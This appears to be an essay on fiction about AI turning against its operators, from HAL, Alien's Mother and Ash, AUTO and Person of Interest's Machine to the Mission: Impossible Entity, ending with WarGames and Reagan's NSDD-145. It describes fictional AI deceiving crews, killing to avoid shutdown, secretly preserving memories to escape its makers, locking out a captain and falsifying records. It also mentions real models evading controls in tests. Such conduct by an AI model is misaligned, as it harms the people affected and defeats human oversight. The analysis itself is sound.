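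After the killings, a computer expert, Simonson, explains over the radio from Earth that HAL was lying. His makers had programmed him to tell the truth about everything else, and the conflict gave him what Simonson calls neurotic symptoms. They centred on the link with Earth, perhaps because HAL blamed the people there for his contradictory instructions. The prospect of disconnection was the final trigger. Simonson doesn't think anyone can blame HAL very much: "We have ordered him to disobey his conscience." He admits that all this is speculative.

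Another draft contains a second HAL, who tells Bowman to ignore the first one's pleading and continue the disconnection. The Register's *2001* (2018), an account of a visit to Kubrick's archive in London, prints part of the scene. According to Archives Hub's *Stanley Kubrick*, the extra computer was there to explain the first one's actions. Kubrick cut the second HAL, along with Simonson's speech and Poole's questions. In the finished film the crew never ask HAL about the secret, so he never has to lie to them directly about it, and the planners' share of the blame is much harder to see.

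Kubrick disliked explaining the film. In a September 1968 *Playboy* interview, quoted in Centauri Dreams' *The People's Space Odyssey* (2020), he asked how much people would enjoy the *Mona Lisa* if Leonardo had written on it that the lady was hiding her rotten teeth. He was more forthcoming with the critic Joseph Gelmis, who interviewed him in 1968 and continued by letter into 1969. In Gelmis's *The Film Director as Superstar*, Kubrick says some ambiguity is valuable because it lets viewers fill in the film for themselves, but he also says HAL went through an "acute emotional crisis" when he couldn't face the evidence that he made mistakes.

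That answer doesn't mention secret orders. It suggests that HAL makes an honest mistake about the AE-35 unit and has a breakdown when people find out. Much of the film fits this reading, especially HAL's boast about his perfect record and his insistence that human error is to blame. The conversation about the rumours fits less well, since a computer worried only about its own accuracy would have no reason to bring them up. Kubrick added that a machine cleverer than people and able to learn from experience could become "as incomprehensible as a human being". If so, a crew can judge such a computer only by its record, and HAL's was flawless until the week he started killing people.

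Mind Matters (2026) describes Kubrick's HAL as "a very cold device" that protects its secret orders, and contrasts him with the guilty machine in Clarke's novel. HAL does sound like a guard at the pod bay doors, but Kubrick told Gelmis that HAL had a nervous breakdown, which is hardly cold. The 2018 essay in The Conversation's *Artificial intelligence talks (and talks)* proposes that HAL kills because of a "bad story" he tells himself, that the crew might compromise the mission. The story is partly true, because the crew did plan to disconnect him. But they meant to keep the ship's automatic systems running and fly on, and Bowman reaches Jupiter without HAL's help.

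### Clarke: truth and its concealment

Clarke wrote his novel alongside the screenplay. SF Encyclopedia's *2001* reports that he finished it two years before the film came out, but Kubrick held it back, to Clarke's frustration. The novel, which explains what went wrong with HAL, came out about three months after the film.

Clarke explains HAL's state of mind in a short chapter of the novel *2001* called "Need to Know". The planners kept the purpose of the flight from Bowman and Poole because the two men would be on television all over the world in the first weeks, and their voices might give the secret away. The three hibernating crew members knew it, but they wouldn't be talking to reporters. HAL knew it too, and he had to spend every day with the two men he was deceiving. Clarke writes that HAL's makers had created him innocent, and that hiding the truth gave him a feeling that in a human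 being would be guilt. The planners' reasons, "Security and National Interest", meant nothing to him, and he was aware only of "the conflict between truth, and concealment of truth".

Under this strain HAL begins to make mistakes, which he can't admit even to himself. People on Earth monitor his performance over the radio link, so the link comes to feel like a conscience, and he breaks it. Clarke calls the secret "a relatively minor problem" that HAL might have lived with if nobody had threatened to disconnect him. HAL has never slept, so he doesn't know that one can wake up again, and he takes disconnection to mean death. In the novel, the planners cause the breakdown, but HAL kills out of fear. The threat he fears is real, because although Mission Control at first considers a temporary switch to control from Earth, it tells the crew to disconnect him after his second fault report. The link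 fails before Mission Control has finished giving them the steps.

The overrides in the novel are different and more bureaucratic. After Poole's death, Bowman decides to wake all three sleepers and asks for manual control of the hibernation equipment. HAL points out that the crew needs only one replacement, offers to do the job himself, and advises Bowman to take a stress pill. When Bowman gives a direct order, HAL quotes a rule that the computer must take over when the crew are "dead or incapacitated", and overrules Bowman because he is plainly upset.

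The rule that HAL takes command if the crew is incapacitated is sensible, since someone or something has to fly the ship. But HAL also decides who is incapacitated, much as Colossus decides what counts as a threat. When Bowman threatens to disconnect him, HAL immediately gives him the controls for waking the hibernating crew. While Bowman is waking the first man, HAL opens both airlock doors and lets out the ship's air. The controls Bowman asked for are useless to him because HAL still runs everything else. One of the ship's designers had once told Bowman that they could make a system proof against accident and stupidity, but not against deliberate malice.

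Bowman survives in an emergency shelter with its own oxygen. He can't cut HAL's power, because HAL has six separate supplies and a nuclear backup, and the ship can't run without HAL. The designers have allowed for this dependence, so Bowman can remove HAL's higher functions and leave the automatic ones working. His instructors discussed how to do it when he was training. The door to HAL's memory has three official seals but isn't locked.

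### 2010: the blame moves to Washington

Clarke returned to HAL in the novel *2010: Odyssey Two* (1982), which Peter Hyams filmed as *2010: The Year We Make Contact* (1984). A new expedition boards the abandoned *Discovery*, where HAL's creator, Dr Chandra, restarts him and works out what happened. HAL's basic purpose was to process information without distorting or concealing it, but he then received orders to conceal some. Anderson, in USC's *2001*, quotes Chandra's angrier summary from the film, "HAL was told to lie by people who find it easy to lie." HAL's instructions conflicted only while there was a crew to deceive, so with the crew dead he could obey both.

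In Clarke's first novel, HAL kills because he is afraid to die. In the sequel, Chandra concludes that HAL killed to resolve a contradiction in his orders. This motive is clearer, but it doesn't explain the timing as well as fear does. HAL had the contradictory orders from the day the ship left, but in both versions of *2001* he harms nobody until he learns that he may be disconnected.

The sequel's novel and film also differ on who gave the orders. In the novel, they came from Heywood Floyd, who is now a member of the expedition. In the film, they came from the National Security Council at the White House and Floyd knew nothing about them, which clears the hero of blame. Anderson thinks the White House's role made HAL's conduct plausible to audiences who had lived through the 1970s, when Americans learned of many White House secrets.

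The film tests Chandra's theory. The expedition has to leave Jupiter quickly and needs HAL to fire the *Discovery*'s engines, after which the ship will probably be destroyed with HAL aboard. Mind Matters' *2010* describes how the crew decide not to tell him, repeating the mistake that caused the first disaster. Chandra reluctantly agrees. But when HAL notices extraordinary things happening to the planet and argues for staying to study them, Chandra finally tells him the truth. HAL thanks him and fires the engines. Afterwards Chandra, who had guessed that Floyd would try something like that, hands him a device meant to disable HAL if the computer rebelled.

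Mind Matters points out that Chandra's decision was, strictly speaking, terrible, since everyone would have died if he had been wrong. Its success supports Chandra's belief that HAL behaves well when he has all the facts, but a single success is weak evidence, and a film made by another director sixteen years later can't settle what went wrong in Kubrick's. HAL may also be calm because he has now been disconnected and woken up again. In Clarke's first novel, he feared disconnection because he had never woken from it.

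### Alien: the company's order

In *Alien*, the commercial ship *Nostromo* is carrying ore back to Earth with a crew of seven. Its computer, which they call Mother, wakes them early because it has picked up a signal from an unexplored world. The crew want to go home, but Ash, the science officer, reminds them that under their contract they must investigate or lose all their pay.

Kane comes back from the surface with a creature attached to his face. Ripley, who is in command while the captain is outside, refuses to let the party in because of the quarantine rules. Ash opens the door anyway. His override looks like kindness at the time, but it leads to the deaths of most of the crew.

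Once the creature has grown and begun killing people, the captain, Dallas, asks Mother how to deal with it and what his chances are, but Mother can't compute an answer. Dallas dies, which leaves Ripley in command and gives her access to the computer. She asks why the science officer has made so little progress against the creature, and Mother refers to a special order that only the science officer may read. Ripley uses an emergency override to display the order, which directs the ship to bring the organism back for analysis, makes everything else secondary, and ends with the words "crew expendable".

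Mother has no stake in this secret. The company restricted the message to one reader, and the computer displays it to anyone with enough authority who asks in the right way. Keeping a secret troubles HAL for months, whereas Mother's secrecy is a setting that Ripley changes in a few seconds. Dallas could presumably have done the same, but he only asked about the creature.

Ash then tries to kill Ripley, and the others discover that he is a robot. The company had put him aboard two days before the voyage, replacing a science officer who had flown with Dallas five times. So the company hides its plan through both a computer that won't display the order and a colleague who pretends there isn't one.

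Mother does lock Ripley out once, near the end. Ripley starts the ship's self-destruct sequence, finds the creature between her and the escape shuttle, and runs back to cancel. The procedure allows cancellation only until five minutes before the explosion. She misses that deadline by a few seconds, and Mother continues the countdown. Ripley swears at the computer, although it is only carrying out a procedure she started, and the people who deserve her anger are those on Earth who want the creature as a specimen.

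### Does the machine stand for its owner?

*Alien* is clearly about an institution, because Mother would be an ordinary ship's computer without the company's order. The evidence for reading *2001* the same way is less direct, but there is quite a lot of it.

The officials in *2001* deceive people long before HAL does. In the 1965 draft, Floyd tells the staff of the moon base that the discovery will stay secret for as long as his Council thinks necessary, and that everyone who knows of it must sign a security oath. Many of them object to the cover story about an epidemic, partly because it will frighten their families. Filmsite compares Bowman and Poole with the people who were told the cover story. On this view, HAL resembles the staff at the base, because he has been given a secret he didn't ask for and ordered to mislead people who trust him.

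The best evidence in either version of *2001* that HAL's orders were at fault comes from Clarke's novel. Mission Control has two other HAL 9000s on Earth, which correctly diagnose a programming conflict in the one on the ship and don't break down themselves. This is close to a controlled comparison, and the obvious difference is that neither computer on Earth has to live with two men it is deceiving.

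The argument for blaming HAL is that nobody told him to kill anyone. The planners asked him to keep a secret, which may have been foolish but isn't unusual. Everyone at the moon base keeps the same secret without killing anyone. If a computer responds to an awkward instruction by killing four people, the fault is in the computer. Kubrick seems to have agreed. He told Gelmis that HAL "took all the initiatives" and caused all the problems in this part of the film. Kubrick also said he wanted people to imagine sharing a planet with machines as clever and emotional as themselves.

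Critics have often believed him. Don Daniels called HAL "technology personified". Anderson treats HAL's murders and disconnection as the basis of a critique in which computers grow more dangerous as they grow more intelligent. Audiences in spring 1968 had little reason to think otherwise, since the film spends a long time on HAL's crimes and death but only about a minute on Floyd's recording.

The evidence favours reading Kubrick's *2001* as expressing a fear of the machine. The strongest arguments for blaming the institution come from a draft he didn't use, a novel whose publication he delayed and a sequel he didn't make. In Clarke's novel, the machine and the institution share the blame, and in *2010* nearly all of it falls on the government.

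*Alien* complicates the division because the company gave the job to a robot, Ash. The order to treat the crew as expendable would have covered a human science officer too, and he might have refused. Ash admires the creature for having no "delusions of morality", and his own lack of them is presumably why he suited his employers. HAL breaks down because his orders offend something like a conscience, whereas Ash has none and carries out a worse order without trouble. An audience could reasonably fear both the company and the robot, since the company can do this only with an employee who never objects.

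Some viewers have taken HAL's name as a reference to IBM, because each of its letters comes just before the corresponding letter of IBM. Clarke always said that the name came from "heuristic" and "algorithmic", and both he and Kubrick denied making a joke. The Register found letters in the archive showing that IBM was keen to be involved in the film but did not want its initials on the computer that kills people. The company evidently expected audiences to blame the manufacturer if they saw its label. But the people who told HAL to keep the secret worked for the government, so even a deliberate joke about IBM would have been aimed at the wrong institution.

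Rojas (2026), in *Forget Skynet*, considers HAL a better warning than the computer in the *Terminator* films because HAL doesn't hate anyone. He gives the example of a person who asks a machine to get them to the airport as quickly as possible. The machine may not know to avoid cutting through a playground, as a human driver would without being told. HAL's problem is different because his instructions are clear enough, but he can't obey them all. Rojas thinks capable systems could cause disasters in either way without malice, and he compares HAL with OpenAI models that got around their controls during tests in July 2026.

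Rojas's argument is persuasive about Clarke's HAL, but the speech by Simonson that he quotes as evidence for the conflict comes from the early screenplay, and Kubrick cut it. He also overstates the contrast with Skynet, because both computers turn on people who want to disconnect them. The stories differ more in what might have prevented the disaster. Nothing in the *Terminator* films suggests that Skynet's operators could have made it safe by being honest with it. Clarke's planners could have told Bowman and Poole the truth before launch and accepted the risk of a slip on television, which would have been a small sacrifice. On Kubrick's explanation, telling the crew the truth would have saved nobody, because HAL would still have been wrong about the AE-35 unit and unable to admit it.

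## 2004 to 2026: surveillance, autopilots and falsified information

Since 2004, writers have often imagined machines that work through household robots, mobile phones, traffic lights or the whole internet. Such a machine is much harder to find and switch off than HAL, whose memory was in a room Dave Bowman could enter, or Colossus, which everyone knew was inside a mountain. It may also control the instruments that a suspicious operator would use to check on it. *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning* (2025) begins with a voice, presumably the villain's, adapting an old description of God as a being whose centre is everywhere and whose circumference is nowhere. The film scholar Gunning (2025) notes in *Impossible Reality* that the voice changes the ending to "There is no center."

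### VIKI and ARIIA

The first of these networked machines, VIKI in *I, Robot* (2004), is still housed in a physical central computer. The film takes little from Asimov's book except the laws of robotics and some names. VIKI belongs to a company that is about to put a new robot in every home, and she commands the robots through the link that delivers their updates from head office. She has decided that people who wage wars and poison the earth can't be trusted to keep themselves alive, so she has the robots impose a curfew and attack anyone who resists. In Asimov's book, Susan Calvin attributes much the same reasoning to the Machines, but they go no further than ruining their critics' careers.

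The scientist who wrote the robots' laws guesses what VIKI is planning, but he can't warn anyone because she keeps him under surveillance. He arranges his own death so that a detective who hates robots will investigate it, and he leaves the detective a trail of clues. The detective destroys VIKI's brain at the company's headquarters, and the robots return to their normal behavior.

In Mike Rianda's animated comedy *The Mitchells vs. the Machines* (2021), a phone assistant called PAL also reaches people through a product they have bought. ABC News' *AI might be watching you* (2026) quotes the fictional company's chief executive, who admits that it may have been a mistake to steal people's data and give it to a very intelligent AI. The family's dog helps to save everyone because the robots short-circuit when they can't decide whether he is a dog, a pig or a loaf of bread.

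In *Eagle Eye* (2008), ARIIA is a Pentagon computer that analyses intelligence. It advises against a missile strike because it isn't confident that the man in view is the wanted terrorist. The President orders the strike anyway, it kills civilians, and attacks on Americans follow. ARIIA then cites the Declaration of Independence, which says that people may abolish a government that has become destructive, and sets out to kill the President and most of his possible successors. It plans to spare the defense secretary, who had agreed with its advice.

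ARIIA was right about the strike. The President was a human in the loop with full authority and good advice, and he made the wrong decision. But the Declaration of Independence gives the right to abolish a government to the people, and nobody appointed ARIIA to exercise it for them.

An airman has locked the plan of the computer, ARIIA, with his biometric data, such as his face and voice. After he dies, ARIIA needs his identical twin to unlock it. It frames the twin as a terrorist and steers him across the country with phone calls, trains, cranes and traffic lights. Such a lock is vulnerable if a computer can use the network to threaten the people who can open it.

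### WALL-E: an order with no expiry date

AUTO, the autopilot in Pixar's *WALL-E* (2008), is an old-fashioned ship's computer with a secret order, and the film's director, Andrew Stanton, plainly had earlier ship's computers in mind. AUTO has a red eye like HAL's. Sigourney Weaver, who played Ripley in *Alien*, voices the ship's other computer, and Stanton joked to her that she now got to be Mother.

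In the film, a company called Buy n Large has governed the Earth and buried it in rubbish. It sends everyone into space on giant liners, supposedly for five years, while robots clean up. The clean-up fails, and in 2110 the company's chief executive, Shelby Forthright, sends the autopilots a directive called A113, which tells them to take control and not to return to Earth. By 2805, when the story takes place, AUTO, the autopilot of the liner *Axiom*, has hidden the order from one captain after another. In the captains' portraits, AUTO appears a little closer behind each successive captain.

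But nobody cancelled the search for life, so the ship still sends probes to look for plants on Earth. Its Holo-Detector will automatically take the ship back to Earth if someone puts a living plant inside. Both conflict with Forthright's order, but this didn't matter while the probes found nothing.

Then a probe called EVE comes back with a seedling. AUTO has the first mate, a robot called GO-4, remove it before Captain McCrea can see it. McCrea finds EVE's storage compartment empty, concludes that she is faulty and sends her for repair. AUTO has hidden the seedling and discredited EVE without refusing an order. GO-4 puts the plant in an escape pod that is set to blow up, but WALL-E, a rubbish-compacting robot who has followed EVE from Earth, rescues it.

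EVE brings the plant to McCrea, who watches her recordings of the ruined planet and decides that people must go back and look after it. AUTO demands the plant, and when McCrea insists on knowing why, AUTO plays him Forthright's message. McCrea points out that the message is centuries old and that the plant proves it wrong, but AUTO considers this irrelevant.

ABC News describes AUTO as "very HAL-like" and as having "been handed all power". The second description is more useful, because Clarke's HAL suffers from keeping his secret, while nothing suggests that AUTO's secret bothers it. AUTO is closer to Mother in *Alien*, which also keeps an order secret because its owner told it to. But Ripley can start working against Mother's order once she reads it, whereas McCrea has the evidence, the text of the order and the rank of captain, and AUTO still locks him in his quarters and throws EVE and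 WALL-E down a rubbish chute.

Forthright is most to blame, though his order may have been sensible when he gave it, since the planet was too toxic. His mistake was to leave out a condition that would end the order. He could have told the autopilots to wait until a probe found a plant, and the ship already had probes and a detector for that purpose.

To regain control, McCrea tricks AUTO into coming for the plant by displaying a picture of it. During the fight that follows, he stands up from the hoverchair in which he has spent his life and turns a switch on AUTO from automatic to manual. The designers had left the switch within any captain's reach, but for seven hundred years no captain had known of a reason to use it, and by McCrea's time standing up took effort.

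Stanton wanted McCrea to seem unchallenged rather than stupid, and the same goes for the passengers, whose robots do everything for them. After a test screening in 2007, he felt that half the audience expected the passengers to die out once they were back on Earth. Pixar added drawings of them farming and building to the end credits. That doubt was reasonable, because turning off the autopilot gives people control of the ship but doesn't teach them to grow food.

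### Person of Interest: a machine that gives only a number

In Jonathan Nolan's television series *Person of Interest* (2011 to 2016), a billionaire programmer named Harold Finch builds a system called the Machine for the American government after the attacks of September 11. The Machine watches security cameras and reads electronic communications in the United States and abroad, and predicts who will be involved in a planned killing. Finch has thought hard about how somebody might misuse it.

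A system that can do this could just as easily be used to find a politician's rivals or an official's former wife. Finch therefore seals the Machine so that nobody can query it or browse what it has collected. It gives out only a person's Social Security number. The number doesn't show whether that person is the likely killer or the likely victim, or when and how the killing will happen, so a human has to investigate before anyone acts.

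Finch designed the Machine to withhold information as a safeguard, and most episodes show the drawbacks. The Machine identifies ordinary murders as well as terrorism, but the government ignores the murders as irrelevant. Finch and a former CIA operative, John Reese, try to prevent them. They waste hours finding information the Machine already has, and sometimes they protect the wrong person.

The safeguard has a more serious weakness on the government's side. Sameen Shaw, an assassin for the secret programme that handles terrorism, receives her targets without knowing where they come from. She trusts the source because it has always been right. When her partner looks into one of their past targets, he finds signs that the man was working for their own government, and their superiors try to have both agents killed. Finch relied on people to check each number before acting on it, but agents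 who can't see the evidence may stop checking.

He also tried to limit the Machine itself, by making it erase its memories every midnight so that it couldn't develop aims of its own. Near the end of the second season, in May 2013, he learns that it has kept its memories by setting up a company, under the name of an invented businessman, whose clerks type them back in from printed pages every day. In the season's final episode, the characters reach the site where the government kept the Machine and find that it has arranged to be moved elsewhere. It has deceived its maker and escaped from its operators, which would be alarming in almost any other story, but viewers are likely to be pleased because the Machine is benevolent.

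Samaritan, the rival system that appears in the third season, began as a project at the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications. Congress cancelled the project once the Machine was ready, but a private intelligence firm, Decima Technologies, gets hold of it. Samaritan has none of Finch's restrictions, so its operators can name a person and ask for everything about them. By an engineer's usual standards, it is easier to control than the Machine, and it is also much more useful to anyone who wants to rule a country.

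John Greer, the former British spy who runs Decima, wants to serve Samaritan rather than rule through it. When it comes online and asks for his commands, he asks what its commands are for him. From then on, Samaritan removes people it considers disruptive, whether or not they have planned a crime. The government official who believes she is supervising it is a figurehead, in roughly the position that *The Chancellor Trap* predicts for ministers. When the two machines talk through human go-betweens, Samaritan argues that humanity needs firm guidance and the Machine argues for free will, but neither has asked anyone's permission to settle the question.

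In the last season Finch can destroy Samaritan only with a computer virus that will also destroy the Machine and much of the world's computing. He hesitates for a long time before he releases it, for much the same reason that Leinster's technician wouldn't shut down the tank. (The Machine survives as a copy on a satellite.)

In the Japanese animated series *Psycho-Pass* (2012), the Sibyl System scans people's minds and scores how likely they are to commit a crime. The police carry guns that Sibyl unlocks only when the target's score is high enough. Inspector Akane Tsunemori aims hers at a man who is about to murder her friend, but his score is low, so the gun stays locked and she has to watch. Sibyl is a network of human brains, many of them taken from criminals whom the scanners couldn't read, but the public believes it is an impartial computer. The government hides how Sibyl works in order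 to protect the system, unlike Finch, who hides data from the government to protect citizens. Tsunemori learns the secret and keeps quiet because she thinks society would collapse without Sibyl.

### What Snowden changed

In June 2013 newspapers began publishing documents from Edward Snowden, a contractor for the NSA. They showed that the agency was collecting records of Americans' telephone calls in bulk and obtaining data from the large internet companies. *Person of Interest* was between its second season, which had ended on 9 May, and its third, which began on 24 September.

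Viewers could now read in the news about the kind of secret mass surveillance the series had depicted. At the Comic-Con convention that July, the show's makers talked about moving further into science fiction to stay ahead of reality. The third season introduces Samaritan and Vigilance, a violent group that claims to defend privacy and ends by putting officials on trial for the surveillance programme. Greer is revealed to have created Vigilance so that its violence would persuade the government to give Samaritan its data. The main dispute is now over who should control what the government sees, rather than whether it is watching.

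*Person of Interest* had introduced the Machine's escape, its hidden intelligence and Greer's firm before Edward Snowden's disclosures began in June 2013. In the first season, an NSA analyst accidentally discovers the secret programme and has to run for his life. The disclosures mainly changed what viewers knew about the show's premise, rather than the premise itself.

The average audience, including people who recorded the programme, fell from about 17.9 million in the second season to 16.2 million in the third. But the network, CBS, had also moved the series from Thursdays at nine to Tuesdays at ten, so we can't tell from these figures whether the news attracted viewers or put them off.

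### The Entity: records that nobody can trust

The Machine and Samaritan see almost everything, and what they see is mostly accurate. In *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* (2023) and its sequel, *The Final Reckoning* (2025), an AI called the Entity can also change what other people see.

The Entity began as an American cyber weapon, intended to sabotage a new Russian submarine, the *Sevastopol*. At the start of the first film, the submarine's crew detect what seems to be an enemy vessel and fire a torpedo at it, but no vessel is there, and the torpedo comes back and sinks them. NORAD's staff had other instruments to check during the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, but the submarine's crew have no window and no source of information except the one the Entity controls.

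The Entity then spreads through the internet. According to a plot summary on IMDb, it gets into the world's major defence systems and leaves without doing anything, which shows governments that it can return at any time. Later it enters the intelligence agencies' networks and corrupts their data. The first intrusion may be nearly as damaging as the second, because if an intruder can alter any file without leaving a trace, officials have to doubt even the files it never touched.

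Falsifying information differs from withholding it or locking operators out, because the officials can open their files and read everything in them but can't tell which parts are true. Joe, the helpful logic in Leinster's story, gave people true answers, which is how the narrator found him. Nobody could find the Entity the same way, because they couldn't trust the answers.

The same thing happens on a smaller scale in Venice. Ethan Hunt, the agent played by Tom Cruise, runs through the streets as his colleague Benji directs him over the radio. The Entity cuts in, perfectly imitating Benji's voice, and sends Hunt the wrong way. His friend Ilsa dies while he is fighting there. Flicks' *Dead Reckoning Part One has a truly great modern villain* reads the scene as expressing the fear that people can no longer trust their eyes and ears. It also points out that the heroes of this series have always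 used rubber masks and voice changers to deceive others in the same way. The film's editor, Eddie Hamilton, told The Academy about another such trick, an AI-generated false face on an airport's security cameras.

In *WarGames*, General Beringer learns from a few telephone calls to the bases that the attack on his screens is false. Such calls would prove very little in the *Mission: Impossible* film released forty years later, because the AI might be imitating the person who answers.

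### Typewriters

The American intelligence agencies respond by going back to paper. According to The Conversation's *Mission Impossible*, the authorities are trying to preserve sensitive data that is no longer safe on any connected computer. *Mission* (2023), a post on a blog about typewriters, welcomes the film's scene in a room full of typists and describes paper and ink as a form of resistance in the battle "to control the truth". The authorities also take back an old analogue satellite from a weather station to run an operations room offline, and Hunt gets his orders on a cassette tape.

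Paper copies offer some protection because a program can alter a million files in a second but needs a person to alter a typed page in a cabinet. However, if the Entity changed a record before the typist copied it, the page contains the false version. The Entity can also get people to act for it. According to IMDb's summary, when governments cut their servers off from the outside world, it bribes and blackmails humans to get inside, much as ARIIA used the airman's twin.

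Real officials have had similar ideas because they worried that somebody would read their documents. In July 2014, after Snowden's disclosures, a German parliamentary committee investigating the NSA considered using typewriters. Slashdot readers debated the plan under the story *German NSA Committee May Turn To Typewriters To Stop Leaks*. One argued that a simple machine is easier to check for spying devices and that typed pages are harder to copy on an industrial scale. Typewriters aren't foolproof, since Soviet agents had once bugged electric ones in the American embassy in Moscow. The officials in the film worry instead that something will rewrite their documents, which encryption or better locks would do less to prevent if the intruder is already inside.

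Members of the profession the film depicts have since raised the same fear. AI Newspaper Today's *CIA Journal Warns AI Is Eroding Digital Trust* summarises an article in the CIA-backed journal *Studies in Intelligence*. The article argues that forged calls and messages may force agencies to return to in-person meetings and dead drops, hiding places where one spy leaves something for another to collect.

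### How the Entity gets the missiles

By the start of *The Final Reckoning*, the falsehoods have reached everyone else. Barker's personal review, *Do the Impossible*, describes a world in which the Entity has turned "fact to fiction and fiction into fact", civil society is falling apart and martial law is normal. The Entity is taking over the nuclear powers' command systems one after another. A doomsday cult helps it and has members in sensitive places, including one aboard the American submarine that carries Hunt.

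A president handed Colossus its missiles in one night, and Skynet was given its own after a long record of success. The Entity seizes its weapons through the network, and its method depends on the arsenals not all falling at once. A government that still controls its weapons can see that it will soon lose them, and that the Entity has taken other countries' weapons or soon will, so it has a reason to fire first. The American President, Erika Sloane, has three days to decide whether to do so, and she refuses. Her refusal seems right, because a first strike would start the war that everyone is trying to prevent, but it depends on her believing that Hunt has a chance. An attempt on her life then gives the Entity the time it needs to take the last of the weapons.

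The film doesn't clearly explain how software on the internet gets into systems that a government would presumably have disconnected by then, though infiltrators could account for some of it. *Mission Impossible(s)*, a podcast episode from Ploughshares, a foundation that works to reduce nuclear danger, discusses the steady growth of the nuclear threat across the series and the appeal of a single hero who can stop it. With such a hero, the writers don't have to explain much about command systems.

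A nuclear war would destroy most of the internet, where the Entity runs, so it demands access to a digital bunker in South Africa to survive. Hunt recovers a module containing the Entity's original code from the sunken *Sevastopol* and connects it to the Poison Pill, a program written by Luther, the team's hacker. The Entity then flees into what it takes for the bunker's computer but is actually a portable drive, which Hunt's colleague Grace pulls out. The Entity, which previously had no centre, is now confined to a device small enough to hand over in Trafalgar Square. The heroes win by deceiving a machine, as Captain McCrea does with his picture of a plant.

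They also have to keep the drive away from their own side. The director of the CIA wants to control the Entity. So did the Director of National Intelligence in the first film, who knew where its code was and told almost nobody. Most of the powerful people in both films see the Entity as a weapon that has fallen into the wrong hands, and they want it for themselves.

### What the film-makers wanted

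Christopher McQuarrie, who directed and co-wrote both films, told the website Collider that he and Cruise had begun talking about information technology as a threat in 2018 or 2019, after using up nuclear, chemical and biological ones. He had put it off because he feared it would be "too intellectual". SlashFilm's *Christopher McQuarrie Likens Mission* quotes him comparing the result with *Top Gun*, which came out in 1986, during the Cold War. He says people brought their anxiety to the cinema and enjoyed the film's reassurance that everything would be all right. He wanted to do the same for their anxiety about technology.

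His co-writer, Erik Jendresen, describes a narrower fear in Creative Screenwriting's *Erik Jendresen Talks Mission Impossible 7*. He talks about fake news, "truth vanishing" and people who lose all agency because they can't tell what is real. He calls the film "science fact", a description that the venue and the voice in Hunt's ear support better than the missiles do.

Neither man can have been responding to ChatGPT, because OpenAI released it in November 2022 and the main filming of *Dead Reckoning* had ended in September 2021. The Entity seems to have taken shape only after a change of cast in 2020, a little later than the conversations McQuarrie remembers. By the time the film opened in July 2023, AI was in the news every day, and Hollywood's actors and writers were on strike partly over its use, so Gizmodo took the villain to be what the industry was fighting. In Looper's *Why Mission*,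 McQuarrie admits to being "a little freaked out" at seeing the film and the technology develop at the same rate.

Gunning doubts that the story matters much. He thinks an action film's plot is a clothesline on which to hang its spectacles, and that viewers of *The Final Reckoning* remember Cruise clinging to the wing of a biplane. He gets slightly wrong how the heroes' gadgets fit together, which is some evidence for his view. But the plot and the stunts are connected. BFI's *Mission* points out that the chase uses ancient biplanes because they aren't connected to the internet, and describes the whole film as a defence of practical film-making against computer-generated images and streaming. On that reading, some of the anxiety about the Entity is the film-makers' own.

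### Films of late 2025 and 2026

Three more recent films put the loss of control in a company, a diner and a courtroom.

In Disney's *Tron: Ares* (October 2025), Julian Dillinger, the grandson of the man who stole Flynn's games in the 1982 film, can bring programs out of the computer as soldiers, but they last only 29 minutes. His best program, Ares, begins to disobey him because he wants to go on living. Julian gives the job to another program, Athena, and tells her to get what he needs by any means. She follows this order literally and kills Julian's mother for trying to stop the operation, and Julian can't take the order back.

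Critics were kinder to Gore Verbinski's comedy *Good Luck, Have Fun, Don't Die*, which opened in American cinemas in February 2026. A man who says he comes from the future walks into a Los Angeles diner and recruits customers to stop an AI that will ruin the world. He has tried this more than a hundred times before, with different groups. He wants to install safety software in the AI, rather than destroy it, before its inventor, a nine-year-old boy, finishes building it. The film is closer to Forster than to *The Terminator* because many of the people around him are already so absorbed in their phones that the AI hardly needs force to control them.

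In Timur Bekmambetov's *Mercy*, released in January 2026, a Los Angeles detective wakes up strapped to a chair, accused of murdering his wife. An AI judge called Maddox gives him ninety minutes to prove his innocence. She shows him the probability that he is guilty, and the chair will kill him if he can't bring it below a fixed threshold. She also lets him search the city's cameras, phones and records. Unlike Walter Child in "Computers Don't Argue", he can see the case against him and get answers to his questions. The burden of proof is still on him, as it was for the welfare recipients in *The Chancellor Trap*.

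Most critics disliked *Mercy*, and several thought it far too friendly to its AI judge, Maddox. The detective proves his innocence. The real killer framed him to avenge a brother, who was the first man the court executed and was also innocent. A police officer had hidden the evidence that would have cleared the brother, because she wanted the new court to look like a success. Maddox had sentenced him on the records she was given, and she could not have known from them that one was missing.

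## How the stories have influenced policy and AI models

Two American presidents watched films about dangerous computers at Camp David, the presidential retreat, and later signed policies about computers. Ronald Reagan saw *WarGames*, in which a teenager reaches a military computer by telephone. Forty years later, Joe Biden saw the first *Mission: Impossible* film about the Entity. There is good evidence that *WarGames* influenced Reagan's policy, but very little that the *Mission: Impossible* film influenced Biden's. Stories may also influence language models, because they learn from huge collections of text that include science fiction.

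### From WarGames to NSDD-145

Lawrence Lasker, one of the two writers of *WarGames*, had known the Reagans since he was a boy handing round snacks at his parents' dinner parties. In MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity Policies*, he recalls seeing Nancy Reagan in a motorcade shortly before the film opened, telephoning her office the next day and arranging a screening. The president watched it on 4 June 1983, the day after its release. Mark Weinberg, a press aide who was in the room, says everyone was quiet at the end until Nancy Reagan asked whether it could really happen. The president's doctor said yes, he had done it himself. (He meant the scene in which the boy gets a payphone to work with the ring from a drinks can.)

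On 8 June Reagan met his national security advisers and 16 members of Congress to discuss arms talks with the Soviet Union. The journalist Kaplan (2016) reports in *‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack* that Reagan put down his notes, described the film's plot in detail and asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like this could happen. A week later Vessey told him that "the problem is much worse than you think". Vessey's answer came from Donald Latham, a Pentagon official who had once worked for the NSA. Latham knew that the agency had been breaking into Soviet and Chinese communications and assumed that other countries could do the same to the United States.

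Kaplan, who drew on interviews and documents from the Reagan Library, says the question set off 15 months of memos and studies. They ended on 17 September 1984, when Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145). The White House directive, *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), set up a committee to make security policy for government computers that handled classified or other sensitive information. It also made the NSA director responsible for approving the standards.

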